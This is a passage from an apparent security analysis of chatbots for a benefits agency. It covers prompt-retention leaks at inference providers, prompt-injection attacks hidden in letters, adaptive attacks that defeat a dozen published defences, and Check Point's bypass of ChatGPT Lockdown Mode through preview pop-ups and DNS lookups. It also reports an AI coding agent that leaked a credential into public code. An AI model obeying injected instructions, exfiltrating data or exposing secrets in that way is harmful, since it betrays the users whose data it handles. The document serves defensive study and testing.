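The ZDR settings also failed in a case that involved no theft. When Dragos sent prompts containing links to a Chinese AI laboratory's models, the laboratory's systems opened the links in over half of the prompts, and in about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The same systems opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American companies hosting the laboratory's models. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link,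 so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of at least the link.

Chinese rules forbid AI providers from unlawfully keeping records that identify a user, but they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They would probably not protect a European agency whose prompts ended up in China.

The study is strong evidence that these leaks happened, because there is hardly any innocent reason to log in with a stranger's AWS key. It doesn't give a breach rate, because many of the 2,000 routes must have passed through the same companies. It could also have missed many leaks, since a thief who copied prompts to read people's medical letters and ignored the keys would not have set off an alarm. An agency could try to detect this kind of theft by planting the file of an invented claimant and watching for messages to that claimant's email address.

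### The responses from OpenRouter and providers

Dragos' findings concerned some of the providers behind OpenRouter, a large router. On 22 November 2026, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. Dragos' researchers had flagged some of the affected providers, and OpenRouter added other endpoints as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

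Neither company has named its three providers, so it is unclear whether OpenRouter removed the same ones where Dragos found thieves. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos' method for regular use and checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding. Endpoints that lost ZDR status must pass validation before they get it back.

The earlier checks seem to have relied heavily on providers' promises. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* describes a setting that sends requests only to endpoints with a ZDR policy, but the setting doesn't control what a provider does with the prompt. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Agreement* defines ZDR even more narrowly, covering only storage by OpenRouter itself. By default, the service also permits providers that may store data, and a customer who opts out of training can still be routed to one that stores prompts for other reasons.

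According to *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, the documentation for another gateway, Tangle, some of its operators report for themselves which provider they use. Tangle cannot verify these reports, so it excludes those operators whenever a customer asks for ZDR.

Several providers have published their own accounts, which describe quite different failures. Together AI's *Security event* concerns customers' prompts from June and July, samples of which the company had stored for software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents put a credential for the stored samples into public code, and that an intruder used it to download them. The samples included five of the researchers' false credentials. ZDR would prevent this kind of loss, because there would be no samples to steal.

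Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises the other two accounts that OpenRouter lists. An intruder took over a Phala server that was running without its full security protections, and could read requests to a DeepSeek model as the server processed them. The exposure lasted from 21 October to 8 November, and deleting the prompts afterwards would not have helped. A routing fault at Novita sent more requests to MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, than customers expected. Cornelißen also reports that Together AI has since made ZDR the default for new accounts.

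In a notice published on 24 November, MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked ZDR. It has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from its security logs. MiniMax says it recorded only links and network addresses, and found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. Dragos has not named the Chinese laboratory in its study, so readers can't tell whether this explanation covers the link in the workplace chat.

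Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of these models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to revoke whatever had leaked. The benefits agency could sensibly follow that advice for a password, but not for a claimant's medical history, which can't be revoked.

### Direct contracts with large laboratories

The prompts went through routers, marketplaces and hosting companies, and to some large American providers. Dragos describes all three breached companies as hosting providers, and several companies can host the models named in the public notices. The study therefore reports no theft from inside a large laboratory such as OpenAI, and its findings should not be applied unchanged to an agency that buys directly from one. A direct contract avoids the marketplace sellers and the undisclosed forwarding, and Dragos says this arrangement carries the least exposure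 of any outside service.

Data sent to large American providers is still exposed. These providers also returned to links in the test prompts, and Cornelißen reports that one did so more than two months after a single request to its search service. This is much weaker evidence than a stolen key, because search services have ordinary reasons to fetch links, but it does mean that the provider had kept the link. A breach at a large provider could also expose more customers at once.

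The company that supplies a chatbot may use another company to run the model. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports a breach at Fireworks AI, an inference provider, that exposed some chats from Notion, a maker of workplace software whose customers may never have heard of Fireworks. The benefits agency should therefore ask its suppliers to name every company that processes its prompts, and require notice before the list changes.

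### Removing personal data before a prompt leaves

An agency that uses an outside model can limit the personal data it sends by running a redaction gateway, which is software on the agency's own machines that removes or replaces personal data before a prompt leaves. Diia.AI's operator describes something similar for names and confidential details. The gateway uses fixed rules to find labelled fields and numbers, but usually needs a language model or a name-recognition program to find personal data in free text. It replaces each detail with a placeholder, records what each placeholder stands for, and restores the real details when the answer comes back.

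Suppose a claimant called Elena Marsh asks why her housing payment fell in October. Under the agency's rules, the payment falls when a child living at home turns 18, because an adult is expected to help with the rent. The gateway treats names, addresses and dates of birth as personal data.

| In the case file | What the provider receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elena Marsh | PERSON-1 | The provider doesn't learn her name |
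| Moved on 1 September from 8 Mill Lane to 31 Harbour Road | Moved on 1 September from ADDRESS-1 to ADDRESS-2 | The model can tell that she moved, but not where |
| Son Tom, born 20 September 2008, lives with her | Son PERSON-2, born DATE-1, lives with her | The model can't tell that he has just turned 18 |
| Off work since June, as the only passenger hurt in the ferry collision | Unchanged | Anyone who finds the news report may learn who she is |

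The ferry collision is an indirect identifier. It contains no name or number, but it applies to only one person, and the local newspaper may have named her. If it did, someone at the provider who looks up the collision can connect her to everything else in the prompt.

The answer is also less reliable. The model's input shows that she moved in September and that the payment fell in October, so the answer may well give the move as the cause. The gateway inserts her real addresses into this wrong explanation, which makes it look more convincing. She might then spend weeks disputing the wrong thing.

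The agency could have its own software replace Tom's date of birth with "turned 18 in September". That would correct the answer and reveal less than the full date, but somebody would have to anticipate that his age matters. The collision is harder to handle, because if the gateway deletes it, the model can't explain a sickness payment that depends on it.

Passwords and access keys are easier to remove from prompts because many have recognisable formats and answers rarely depend on them. McDaniel recommends blocking them on the employee's laptop, before the prompt is sent. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells a product that does this, but the advice makes sense given a study in which thieves tried stolen keys within hours.

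The gateway also becomes a target, because it handles the original prompts and keeps the list of placeholders. Microsoft (2026) described attacks on AI gateways and related systems that exposed model providers' keys and database connection details.

### The case for outside providers

People who favour outside providers argue that the agency's own servers could be less safe than a provider's. The agency may have a handful of administrators who also look after other systems, such as payroll. A large provider can employ specialists who work almost entirely on securing model servers, and it can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

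Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, counted 2,130 publicly disclosed AI-related vulnerabilities in 2025, 34.6% more than in the previous year. They also found many AI servers on the internet that ran outdated software and lacked proper security controls. Zenity Labs explains that self-hosted model servers, many of which don't require a login, are easy to find because they use predictable network ports and reveal details about themselves to anyone who connects.

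These findings come from security vendors and describe neglected servers, and the agency can manage its own more carefully. If it lets only its own application connect to the model server, a stranger scanning the internet won't find it. Patching is harder to avoid. The agency might well use SGLang, the program through which the intruder got into NEAR AI. Its staff would then have to notice when such a flaw was announced, test the fix and install it while claimants were using the service.

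But the three providers in the Dragos study were specialists too, and they missed intruders that an outside researcher found. So an agency shouldn't assume that an outside company is competent. It should find out how quickly the company patches its servers and whether it allows tests with false secrets.

Cost and quality also matter when deciding whether to self-host. The cheapest complete self-hosting machine that Dragos lists costs $6,950, and it might suit a small office but not a national benefits service. Dragos thinks most teams should self-host only their most sensitive work. The agency could follow that advice by sending general policy questions to a commercial model and questions about case files to its own.

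Keeping the file on the agency's machines doesn't make the in-house model any better at ignoring the hidden paragraph in the landlord's letter. The model could even be worse at it, because the agency may only be able to afford to run a small one, and smaller models followed injected instructions most often in the experiments by Khodayari and colleagues.

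## Whether filters can be relied on and what restrictions cost

Wherever the model runs, the agency still has to deal with the landlord's paragraph. It can try to catch the paragraph with a filter, or restrict the assistant so that it does no harm if the paragraph gets through. People who favour restriction argue that a determined attacker will get past any filter, while those who favour filtering reply that a heavily restricted chatbot isn't much use. Researchers have tested both claims, though rarely in the same study.

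### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of old attacks. An adaptive attack is harder to stop because the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack until it succeeds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, attacked 12 published defences this way. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

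The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with instructions injected into the material the model reads. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate against it.

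| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's input | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
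| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Using a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every test |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly guard against jailbreaks, so their results are less relevant to the landlord's letter. The other ten defenses are meant to stop prompt injection. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time without the user's request. If the model still makes the same tool calls, MELON classifies them as the result of instructions in a document.

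The attackers' access varied between tests, from a complete copy of the model to only sending it text and reading the output. After each attempt against a filter, they saw its confidence score for having detected an attack. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours.

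The landlord gets much less feedback, because he posts a letter and learns nothing unless an email comes back. But three of the four filters are not proprietary, so a more skilled attacker could test letters on their own copies and send the agency only the version that works.

The study also included an online competition with more than 500 people. In a selected group of scenarios, at least one participant broke every scenario, while an automated search broke 69% of them. Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but these counts don't show how often a typical participant failed.

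Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter could catch more of them only by also flagging many harmless documents. The benefits agency would have the same problem with its mail, since many legitimate letters ask someone to update an address and send a confirmation.

Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either, which adds to doubts that Yang's nearly independent layers would hold against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

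None of the 12 defences limits what a deceived model can access, so the study doesn't show how well a design like CaMeL would resist attacks. Five of the ten people who wrote CaMeL's paper also worked on this study. They may have expected filters to fail, but each attack either worked or didn't, and the researchers checked the successes by hand.

### Measurements of newer models

The study used models from 2025 or earlier, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some newer models resist injection much better, according to their system cards, in which developers report how they tested a model. Anthropic publishes detailed figures for its Claude models, which GOV.UK Chat uses.

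VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The coding results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from a reading of the system card by Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the results of a general test by the security company Gray Swan.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
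|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating programs on a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating programs on a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating programs on a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
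| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Prompt injection attacks also had a success rate of zero against Opus 5, from July, across 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. That very good result explains The Decoder's headline, though the article also notes OpenAI's statement the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

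Zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If attacks succeeded in 2% of the situations such a browser might encounter, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 7% of the time, because 0.98¹²⁹ is 0.07. The test also covered Anthropic's own software, so an agency that built its own application around the same model might not get the same protection.

Progress hasn't been steady. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Yet Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports outside researchers' complaint that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline. The researchers found similar declines in OpenAI's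 documentation for GPT-5.5. Both statements about Mythos 5 can be true, because Anthropic's own summary places it between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests, so it did worse than one of them.

The results for Opus 4.6 are the most useful to the benefits agency. The model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but gave way in more than three-quarters of cases when it operated a screen, a much larger difference than the safeguards made. An agent that operates a screen can click on nearly anything, which gives an attacker more to work with. The comparison supports the case for restriction, even though it comes from a test of how well a model resists attack.

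These rates also don't measure data theft directly. In tests of this kind, an attack usually counts as successful if the model follows the injected instructions, whether or not any private data leaks. Some attacks in the 2025 study only had to make a model print a particular phrase.

### A small success rate over many attempts

Willison's view that 99% detection is a failing grade depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

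1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634,

or about 63%. Reducing the rate per attempt to 0.1% brings this down to about 10%. But an attacker who then makes 1,000 attempts is back at 63%, and software can produce 1,000 versions of a letter quite cheaply.

Attempts aren't really independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once in 86% of cases, but the measured rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts. Some scenarios probably resist almost every version of an attack while others give way quickly, so assuming independence overstates the danger from one persistent attacker in one situation. Even so, the attacker got through in 57.1% of cases with the safeguards on, which is not very reassuring.

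The formula works better for many unconnected attackers. Suppose 100 landlords each send the agency a letter with their own hidden instruction, and each letter has a 1% chance of working. On average, one letter will work, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

The meaning of a published attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If Fable 5's 0.41% were the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the attacker would almost always fail. A buyer comparing two products should therefore ask for the rates after one attempt and after 200, both with and without the safeguards.

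### The tasks that CaMeL gives up

Restricting what the assistant can do makes repeated attempts much less of a threat. If the assistant cannot email the landlord, he can send 1,000 letters and still not receive the address. The objection is that the claimant and her caseworker also lose useful functions.

CaMeL labels data by its source and checks those labels before each tool call. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), who built it, report in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, while an unprotected agent completed 84% without that guarantee. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks.

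An earlier version of the same paper reported 67%, so it seems engineers can recover some of the lost usefulness. Better models may recover more, because CaMeL's planning model has to write a correct program before anything has read the documents, which is difficult for a weak model even when the task is safe.

Better models won't recover all the usefulness lost to CaMeL's restrictions, though. A caseworker might open a letter and tell the assistant to follow whatever instructions it contains. CaMeL is designed to prevent the letter's contents from determining what the assistant does next, so the caseworker would have to read the letter and give the instructions herself. That takes longer but is probably what the agency wants when the letter comes from a stranger.

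The security guarantee is also limited, because the interpreter enforces policies as written, including mistaken ones. A completion rate doesn't measure the time staff spend on approvals, which may matter more to the agency than a few failed tasks.

### What ChatGPT loses in Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a restricted version of ChatGPT, for organisations' accounts in February 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. The mode closes the channels through which injected instructions could send data out, but doesn't try to stop those instructions from reaching the model. Closing them would remove one of the three conditions for data theft. Willison (2026) wrote that the mode "looks really good to me".

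OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the functions that the mode disables or limits. The examples in the last column assume that a caseworker at the benefits agency uses ChatGPT for general research.

| Function | In Lockdown Mode | What the caseworker might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only saved copies of pages | Today's version of a local rent table |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web | A map or chart from a website |
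| Deep research, which runs long searches and writes a report | Off | A survey of recent tribunal decisions |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites | Off | Help with a form on another agency's site |
| Code in Canvas, an editing window | Cannot connect to the network | A calculator that looks up current rates |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse | Analysis of an online spreadsheet, unless she uploads it herself |

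Access to connected apps, such as email, depends on the account. For personal accounts, the mode blocks live access and changes to outside services where these conflict with its protections. In larger workplaces, administrators choose which apps and actions stay on. OpenAI advises them to avoid actions that write data where an attacker might be able to see it. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky, although an attacker can still use the app to get private data and send it out by another route.

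With the mode on, people can still upload files, generate images and share conversations. The mode doesn't change whether OpenAI may train on what they type, nor does it affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user on a personal account can switch the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient but lets them remove the protection just when they want a blocked feature.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. That seems right for people who rely on those features, but the benefits agency's claimants don't need them. A claimant who uploads a letter and asks what it means needs no live web page, and her answer can be plain text. How much usefulness a restriction removes therefore depends heavily on the job, and an average over all users would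 give the agency very little information.

### The exit that nobody listed

ChatGPT's HTML previews are small working pages that played a part in the account takeover described by Goyal. Check Point found that the previews could be used to get data out, and they weren't on the list of functions that Lockdown Mode restricted.

OpenAI ran each preview in a sandbox and intercepted attempts to contact outside sites or open new windows so that the user could approve them first. But as The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains, the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-up windows to open and to escape the sandbox. The researchers found a way to open a window that OpenAI's interception didn't cover, and Lockdown Mode no longer applied to anything in it.

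Check Point built a malicious GPT that sent a victim's messages to the researchers' server during an ordinary conversation. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can make and share. The window opened without a click in the desktop app, but in a web browser the victim first had to click inside the preview.

*ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) distinguishes what Check Point demonstrated from what it claimed. Check Point demonstrated a leak of chat messages from one desktop app, but claimed the flaw could have exposed whole chat histories and uploaded files. It also wrote in a blog post that the no-click risk applied however people used ChatGPT, but its technical report shows this only for the desktop app. Even the narrower result is serious, because the mode was mainly meant to prevent this kind of leak.

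OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had removed the two permissions that allowed the pop-ups. Check Point confirmed that the attack no longer worked and published its findings on 5 November. The disclosures report no attacks on real customers.

OpenAI had overlooked a channel before. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data could leave the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. According to Brinsa, that environment was supposed to have no direct internet access but could still look up websites' network addresses. A lookup includes the site's name, so an attacker can hide data in an invented name and read it when the request reaches a server they control. OpenAI said it had already found the problem itself, and it finished fixing it on 20 February.

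An attacker needs only one way to send data out, so closing nine out of ten doesn't make a leak 90% less likely. Suppose a product has 30 features that could send data out, and the developers have an independent 2% chance of overlooking each one. The chance that they overlook at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Each new feature raises that chance, and Brinsa notes that HTML previews arrived in the same month that OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode.

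An overlooked route for leaking data is worse than a missed attack in one respect, because anyone who finds it can keep using it. It is also easier to fix. When OpenAI removed the two permissions, it stopped every attack that used that route, however the instructions were worded. Updating a filter to recognise one malicious message doesn't guarantee that it will catch the next.

Developers can reduce the number of routes for data leaks they miss by blocking all outgoing connections except the few the chatbot needs. If they forget to allow a feature, it fails and somebody complains, whereas a feature left off a list of things to block would keep working unnoticed. The rule has to cover the user's device as well as the server, since a claimant's browser can contact a website without going through the agency's firewall. Developers also need to check each permitted destination, because it may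 pass data on, as Teams did in EchoLeak.

### A test that covers both questions

The 2025 study measured attacks but did not set out to compare how useful the defended chatbots remained. CaMeL's comparison did measure usefulness, but it used a benchmark whose fixed attacks had made several weak defences look strong. Check Point studied only the ways data could leave one product. These results can't be combined into a ranking, and Nasr and colleagues warn that even their own 12 figures aren't comparable with each other.

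A better test would give every design the same work. The benefits agency could build a test copy of its assistant and fill it with invented claimants, then create four versions that use the same model:

- one with no added protection
- one with filters
- one with restrictions, such as CaMeL's labels or a rule that email goes only to a verified address
- one with both filters and restrictions

Each version would answer the same few hundred questions. Some should be easy to answer safely, such as why a payment fell. Others should require information from an outsider's letter, because restrictions are most likely to spoil those tasks. The testers would also include honest letters that contain requests, to measure how many the filters block.

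Each version would then face attackers who know exactly how it works and have the same time, computing power and number of attempts. Reusing attacks developed against one version would make the other look safer than it is. The team should include people as well as software, since people did better in the 2025 study, and some of them should be specialists in web security. A team that only reworded letters would probably have given Lockdown Mode a perfect score, because the way out was in the preview window.

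An attack would count as successful if private data reached somebody who wasn't entitled to it. The testers could put a unique false address in each invented file, much as Dragos put false secrets in its prompts, and use ordinary software to search for it in everything that left the server or the claimant's device. They would also have to examine any unexpected connection by hand, in case the attacker had encoded the address. Nasr and colleagues found that AI models used as judges can be unreliable and are open to attack, so the testers shouldn't leave the scoring to an AI model.

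The results need to include three figures for each version:

- the leak rate after 1, 15 and 200 attempts
- the share of tasks completed correctly, both with and without an attack under way
- the share of harmless requests that the software blocked or sent to a person for approval

Any one of these is easy to improve by making the others worse. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question leaks nothing, and a filter that never flags anything has no false alarms. The third figure should include approval requests because otherwise CaMeL could pass difficult decisions to a caseworker without the added work being counted. Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. If the agency receives 10,000 honest letters a day and a filter wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to review 100 letters a day.

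If a version leaked in none of 300 independent attack scenarios, the agency could be fairly confident that its true leak rate was below about 1%. To be as confident that the rate was below 0.1%, it would need around 3,000 scenarios without a leak. That is a lot of work for human attackers, so software would have to make most of the attempts.

If the filtered version still leaked almost nothing after 200 attempts, the agency would have little reason to give up useful functions. If the restricted version completed nearly as many tasks as the unprotected one, the complaint about usefulness would be much weaker, at least for this kind of chatbot. The version with both might be the best, since filters might catch false claims that restrictions let through. But the agency would have to check that the filters prevented enough extra harm to justify holding up honest letters.

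## How the guidance is checked with practitioners and industry

A test like that needs a working copy of the assistant, hundreds of invented case files and weeks of skilled attackers' time. People who write guidance on chatbot security often use an easier method, which is to show their work to practitioners, collect comments or scores, and describe the result as validated.

Checking the guidance can mean testing at least four claims: that the list of threats is complete, that practitioners find the guidance useful, that an organisation can implement it, and that the safeguards stop attacks. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, the benefits agency's developers could find a checklist easy to follow even if it never mentioned letters from landlords.

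| Claim | What could test it | What the benefits agency might do |
|---|---|---|
| The threats are complete | Separate teams list threats and compare; analysts check the list against past incidents | See whether the list leads anyone to think of the landlord's letter |
| Practitioners find it useful | Researchers watch people use it on real work, then interview them | Record which design decisions its developers change |
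| An organisation can implement it | Engineers build the design or audit a live system against it | Find out whether old case files have the access labels the design needs |
| The safeguards stop attacks | Attackers who know the design try to get past it | Plant instructions in letters and count the leaks |

### STRIDE at a South African insurer

In the master's thesis *Data Security in Chatbots for the Insurance Industry*, Bokolo (2023) studied two chatbots at a South African company that insures property, businesses and cars. One chatbot, iAssist, handles questions about claims, staff matters, and personal and commercial policies. The other deals with customers over WhatsApp so that they don't have to speak to a consultant.

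Bokolo interviewed ten people chosen by job: two security experts, two developers, two testers, two users and two managers. This is a sensible way to learn how a chatbot works, because a tester and a manager know different things about it, but ten colleagues can't represent an industry.

Security experts at the company then analysed the chatbots with STRIDE, the checklist that Moia and colleagues also used. Microsoft developed STRIDE, whose letters stand for six kinds of threat.

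| Threat | Meaning | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | The former partner logs in with the claimant's password |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | A thief replaces her bank account number |
| Repudiation | Doing something and being able to deny it | A caseworker looks up a neighbour, and the log shows only the assistant's service account |
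| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone not entitled to it | The landlord receives her new address |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Somebody floods the assistant with questions on payment day |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access beyond one's rights | A claimant gets the assistant to open the fraud guidance |

In *Elicitation of security threats and vulnerabilities in Insurance chatbots using STRIDE* (Bokolo and Daramola, 2024), each expert filled in a template with security goals, threats and weaknesses, and the experts settled their differences in joint meetings. Bokolo turned the results into diagrams that pair attacks with defences. The paper reports that most of the threats came from tampering, elevation of privilege and spoofing.

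Three security specialists and two chatbot developers, all from the same insurer, then rated the finished threat model. They used the System Usability Scale (SUS), a standard questionnaire of ten statements that people score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half the statements are favourable, for example that the threat model is easy to use, and half are unfavourable. The overall score is

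SUS = 2.5 × [(X − 5) + (25 − Y)],

where X is the total for the favourable statements and Y is the total for the unfavourable ones. It runs from 0 to 100.

Bokolo reports a mean of 79.4, which the thesis classes as good. The calculation mistakenly gives one evaluator an X of 30, but X is the sum of five answers of at most 5 each, so it can't exceed 25. Reducing it to 25 and correcting a small rounding error lowers the mean to 77, which is still in the "good" band.

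The larger problem is that none of the questionnaire's ten statements addresses whether a threat is missing or whether a defence works. The score shows that five people expected the threat model to be usable, but they hadn't yet used it to protect a chatbot. The evaluators also praised it as thorough and comprehensive, but this was their opinion, not the result of a check. Bokolo acknowledges that nobody evaluated the model in practical use and recommends doing so, preferably at several companies.

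The threats under information disclosure include ransomware, stolen portable devices and insecure default settings, but none involves instructions hidden in content the chatbot reads. The insurer's chatbots may not have run on a language model, in which case the list didn't need to cover such instructions. But a company that copied the list for a newer chatbot that does run on one would start with a serious gap, which the good SUS score would not reveal.

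### Looking for missing threats

STRIDE would classify the landlord's attack as information disclosure, but nothing in that category would lead an analyst to think of a letter. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* adapts STRIDE to address this. Analysts draw the data flows of a healthcare system, mark its security boundaries, and look for conventional attacks, attacks on the model, and attacks through conversation. The paper argues for covering all three in one exercise because an attacker can combine them. EchoLeak, for example, needed both a deceptive email and a gap in a link filter.

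A chatbot that queries a database raises other threats, which analysts thinking of document search can easily overlook. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) lists five, including wrong joins, in which the query links records that don't belong together, and identifier confusion. At the benefits agency, either could put another claimant's payment in the answer, even with no attacker involved. A third is the silent data subset, in which the answer uses only some of the relevant records and the user isn't told.

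The most thorough attempt to fill such gaps concerns privacy. Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026), in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, extended LINDDUN, an established method for finding privacy threats. Like STRIDE, it takes its name from its categories:

- linking pieces of data about a person
- identifying the person
- non-repudiation, which leaves people unable to deny something they said or did
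- detecting that someone was involved in something
- disclosing, collecting or storing too much data
- unawareness and unintervenability, which leave people uninformed or without control
- non-compliance with laws or standards

Analysts using the two methods can reach opposite conclusions about the same log. Under STRIDE, it is a threat if a user can deny having asked a question, whereas under LINDDUN it can be a threat if the user can't deny it. Liao and colleagues describe a personnel chatbot whose stored voice recordings could expose an employee who had asked about something sensitive. Logging questions, inputs and tool calls, as ANSSI advises, helps to catch the landlord, but it also creates a lasting record of a claimant's question about, say, leaving a violent partner. A security review alone could approve that log without anyone raising the privacy risk.

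The researchers, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the technology company Huawei, surveyed academic papers (they give the number as 58 in one place and 65 in another) and analysed an open-source HR chatbot that answers questions such as how many days of leave an employee has left. Three researchers mapped the chatbot's data flows, applied the existing version of LINDDUN and listed 127 threats. Two industry practitioners reviewed the list.

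Using both sources was worthwhile because the papers covered some threats much more than others. About 45% dealt with a system leaking data to its user, and only 13% with an AI agent leaking data to other systems. A threat list based only on research papers would therefore cover training data extraction in detail but include little on the risks of an assistant that sends email.

The extension adds nine specific types of threat to LINDDUN. One is fabrication, in which an organisation treats personal data that the model invented as if it were accurate. Another is interference with personal decisions. For example, a personnel chatbot might tell an employee that her holiday has been approved and later deny having said so.

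Liao and colleagues then tried the extended method on a different system, an assistant made of several AI agents that can book travel, order food and write messages. A team of three found 98 threats. Nine belonged to the new types and the rest fitted existing LINDDUN categories, so the team needed no further types. In response to feedback from the exercise, the researchers added 36 examples about agents to the guidance.

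This is better evidence of completeness than a usability score, since the second system could have exposed a gap. It is still fairly weak, because the team already had the extended method when it searched and was most likely to find the threats that method describes. Two practitioners also reviewed this list, but according to the paper's ethics statement, no external participants were involved, so the reviewers weren't independent of the project.

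Two teams that work separately can give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one team finds a threats, the other finds b, and c appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = ab / c.

Suppose one team lists 40 threats to the benefits agency's assistant, the other lists 30, and 20 threats appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten are still missing.

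The formula assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a threat whether or not the first team found it. In practice both teams find the obvious threats, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low, so there are probably more than ten. The teams should also come from different backgrounds, because someone from a domestic abuse charity would probably think of the former partner long before a network engineer did.

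Each of the insurer's experts completed a template before the joint meetings, so they had the data for such an estimate. A published count of the threats that only one expert found would have been more informative than the SUS score.

### Reviewers who approve invented threats

Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and accept threats that aren't real. In *Less is more*, Mbaka and Tuma (2026) measured how often this happens. They hired 68 freelance practitioners through Upwork, all of whom had scored at least 75% on a screening test. Each practitioner read about two software systems and judged 20 threats, half of them real and half invented. The systems dealt with storing and deploying software rather than chatbots, but the task is close to reviewing a draft list of chatbot threats.

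Some participants also received a diagram of the system's data flows, some could ask a language model for advice, some had both, and some had neither.

| Extra material | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Invented threats rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| Diagram | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Language model | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Diagram and language model | 9.1 | 4.1 |

The practitioners got about 13 of 20 right on average, and the extra material made no clear difference. In an earlier pilot, 41 master's students also averaged about 13 after four and a half hours of training. Of the 68 practitioners, 66 put their confidence above 60%. That is not far off for people who got two-thirds of the answers right, but most of their errors were answering yes when the correct answer was no.

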